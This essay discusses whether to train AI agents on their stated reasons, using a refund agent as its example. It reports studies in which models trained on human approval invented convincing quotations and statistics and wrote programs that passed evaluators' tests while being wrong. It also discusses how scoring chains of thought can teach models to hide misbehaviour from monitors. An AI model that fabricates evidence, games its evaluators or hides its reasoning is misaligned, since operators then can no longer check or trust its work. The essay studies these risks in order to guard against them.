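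Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python then judged the models' work before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted, before → after | Judgements in error, before → after |
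|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simple tests (programs) | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. When the reward was based on ratings of arguments, the readers' judgements after training were less accurate than random guessing. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

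After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and had subtler errors. It had invented evidence before training too, but what it invented afterwards was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. A refund agent could similarly claim that a customer has returned half her orders. An operator who judges only how reasonable this sounds will probably accept it, even though the order history would show whether it is true.

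As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The readers also had only three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is too much to read carefully in that time. A refund file is much shorter, so an operator who reads all of it should be harder to mislead. The models are also old and small. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but they may also give more convincing arguments for the ones they make.

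Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, flattering or long. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) show that explanations can still lead people and model judges to accept wrong answers. Neither study trained a model on approval, so they don't show how strongly current training exploits this weakness. They do suggest that approval wouldn't be a safe training target even if a model replaced the operator.

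### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

An operator that trains its agent on reasons also has to choose whether to score the stated rationale alone or the chain of thought as well. Penalising bad reasoning in the chain of thought can teach the model to hide it.

An unscored chain of thought may be useful because training puts less pressure on the model to make it look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that such a chain of thought may contain information that training rewards a model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. The refund agent's chain of thought, for example, might mention the customer's new account when its rationale does not.

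In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for training the company's most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company had introduced safety cases and evaluates, during training and before release, how well monitors can read its models.

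It is difficult to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, and in some of the training for recent OpenAI models they saw it by accident. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. A single lapse may therefore do little harm, but that is a weak reason to score the chain of thought on purpose.

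Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not keep it informative indefinitely. OpenAI had earlier found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is less optimistic. It found that better base models and some design changes made models better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could make them better at controlling what they write in one. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

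If the shop trains its agent, it should therefore score only the rationale and keep the chain of thought for investigation. Rewarding the rationale could still change the chain of thought indirectly, so a chain of thought that shows no problems doesn't prove that the training worked.

### Whether to train on reasons at all

The case for training on reasons is fairly strong. An operator who finds that an agent refuses new customers for a bad reason has good cause to correct it. Wang and colleagues' combined reward improved the model's verdicts on outside benchmarks. It also changed the kind of reasons the model gave, and 98.7% of them cited specific evidence after training, according to the model that labelled them. Specific reasons are easier for an operator to check, though Wen's study of readers shows that people may accept specific evidence without checking it.

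The argument against this training is that rationale match may be the operator's only early warning of a fault. The measure can reveal the new-account rule before the promotion because the agent has had no particular reason to write what the operator wants to read. If the shop trains the agent to produce matching reasons, a match rate of 95% could mean either that the fault is gone or that the operator can no longer see it.

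For most shops, it seems better to correct the agent by clarifying the policy and training on verified decisions, including decisions on requests that the plausible rules would treat differently. The match rate then remains a fairly independent check. The agent's reasons can still get worse, as Wang and colleagues found when they trained on verdicts alone, but the shop would see that decline in its match rate. If it rewarded the reasons themselves, it might not notice that the agent had merely learned to give the right ones. Where decisions are hard to verify, rewarding reasons may still be worthwhile, even though it makes the match rate a less independent check, provided that the shop keeps a separate way to measure the result.

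### Separate cases, operators and scorers

If the shop does train on reasons, it can use one operator's notes for training and have a second operator judge other requests for measurement. A different model, or a person, scores those requests. Neither the agent nor anyone who writes its instructions sees the second operator's notes.

Testing on new cases exposes an agent that has memorised answers to old ones. Testing with a second operator can show that it has learned one person's favourite phrases, and using a new scorer can reveal that it has learned to exploit a lenient one. For example, if the training scorer always accepts "wrote promptly" for "wrote within the return window", the agent may stop checking the deadline, which a stricter scorer would notice. If match rises by 25 points on the training requests but only 5 on the measurement requests, most of the improvement is specific to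 the training conditions.

The separation between training and measurement weakens over time if the shop adjusts the agent after every measurement and keeps whichever version scores best, because the measurement requests then become part of the selection. The shop should use these requests sparingly and replace them regularly. Full separation also takes a second operator's time, but a shop with only one operator can still use different cases and a different scorer for training and measurement.

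No study cited here tests this whole arrangement on a working agent, but Wang and colleagues' experiment comes close to parts of it. A small Qwen model scored the reasons during training, and DeepSeek-R1 scored them afterwards. The combined reward's gain was large on the mixed test set, which came from the same collection of expert comments as the training material, but slight on creative writing, which other people had annotated. The mixed test set alone would therefore have overstated how far the improvement extended. Because the annotators and the subject both changed, the experiment can't separate their effects. The combined arm still did much better on creative writing than the outcome-only arm, so the reward had some value there too.

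In Wen and colleagues' study, the trained model misled evaluators even though they hadn't supplied the ratings behind its reward. The evaluators, who were students, wrote tests that the model had never seen, and wrong programs still passed them. In one example, the program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training. Using new evaluators didn't help much because they had the same habits as the people whose judgement the training had imitated. The full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, did expose the errors.

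A second refund operator who skims files the way the first does would add little protection. The measurement needs to be more thorough than the training signal, as well as separate from it. The second operator should have time to check every cited fact in the order record, and the shop should run the counterfactual test on the trained agent. That test is harder to pass by wording alone because it depends on what the agent does. Even if the shop later trained on it, the agent would have to change its decisions to score better, though perhaps only for the facts that the test varies.
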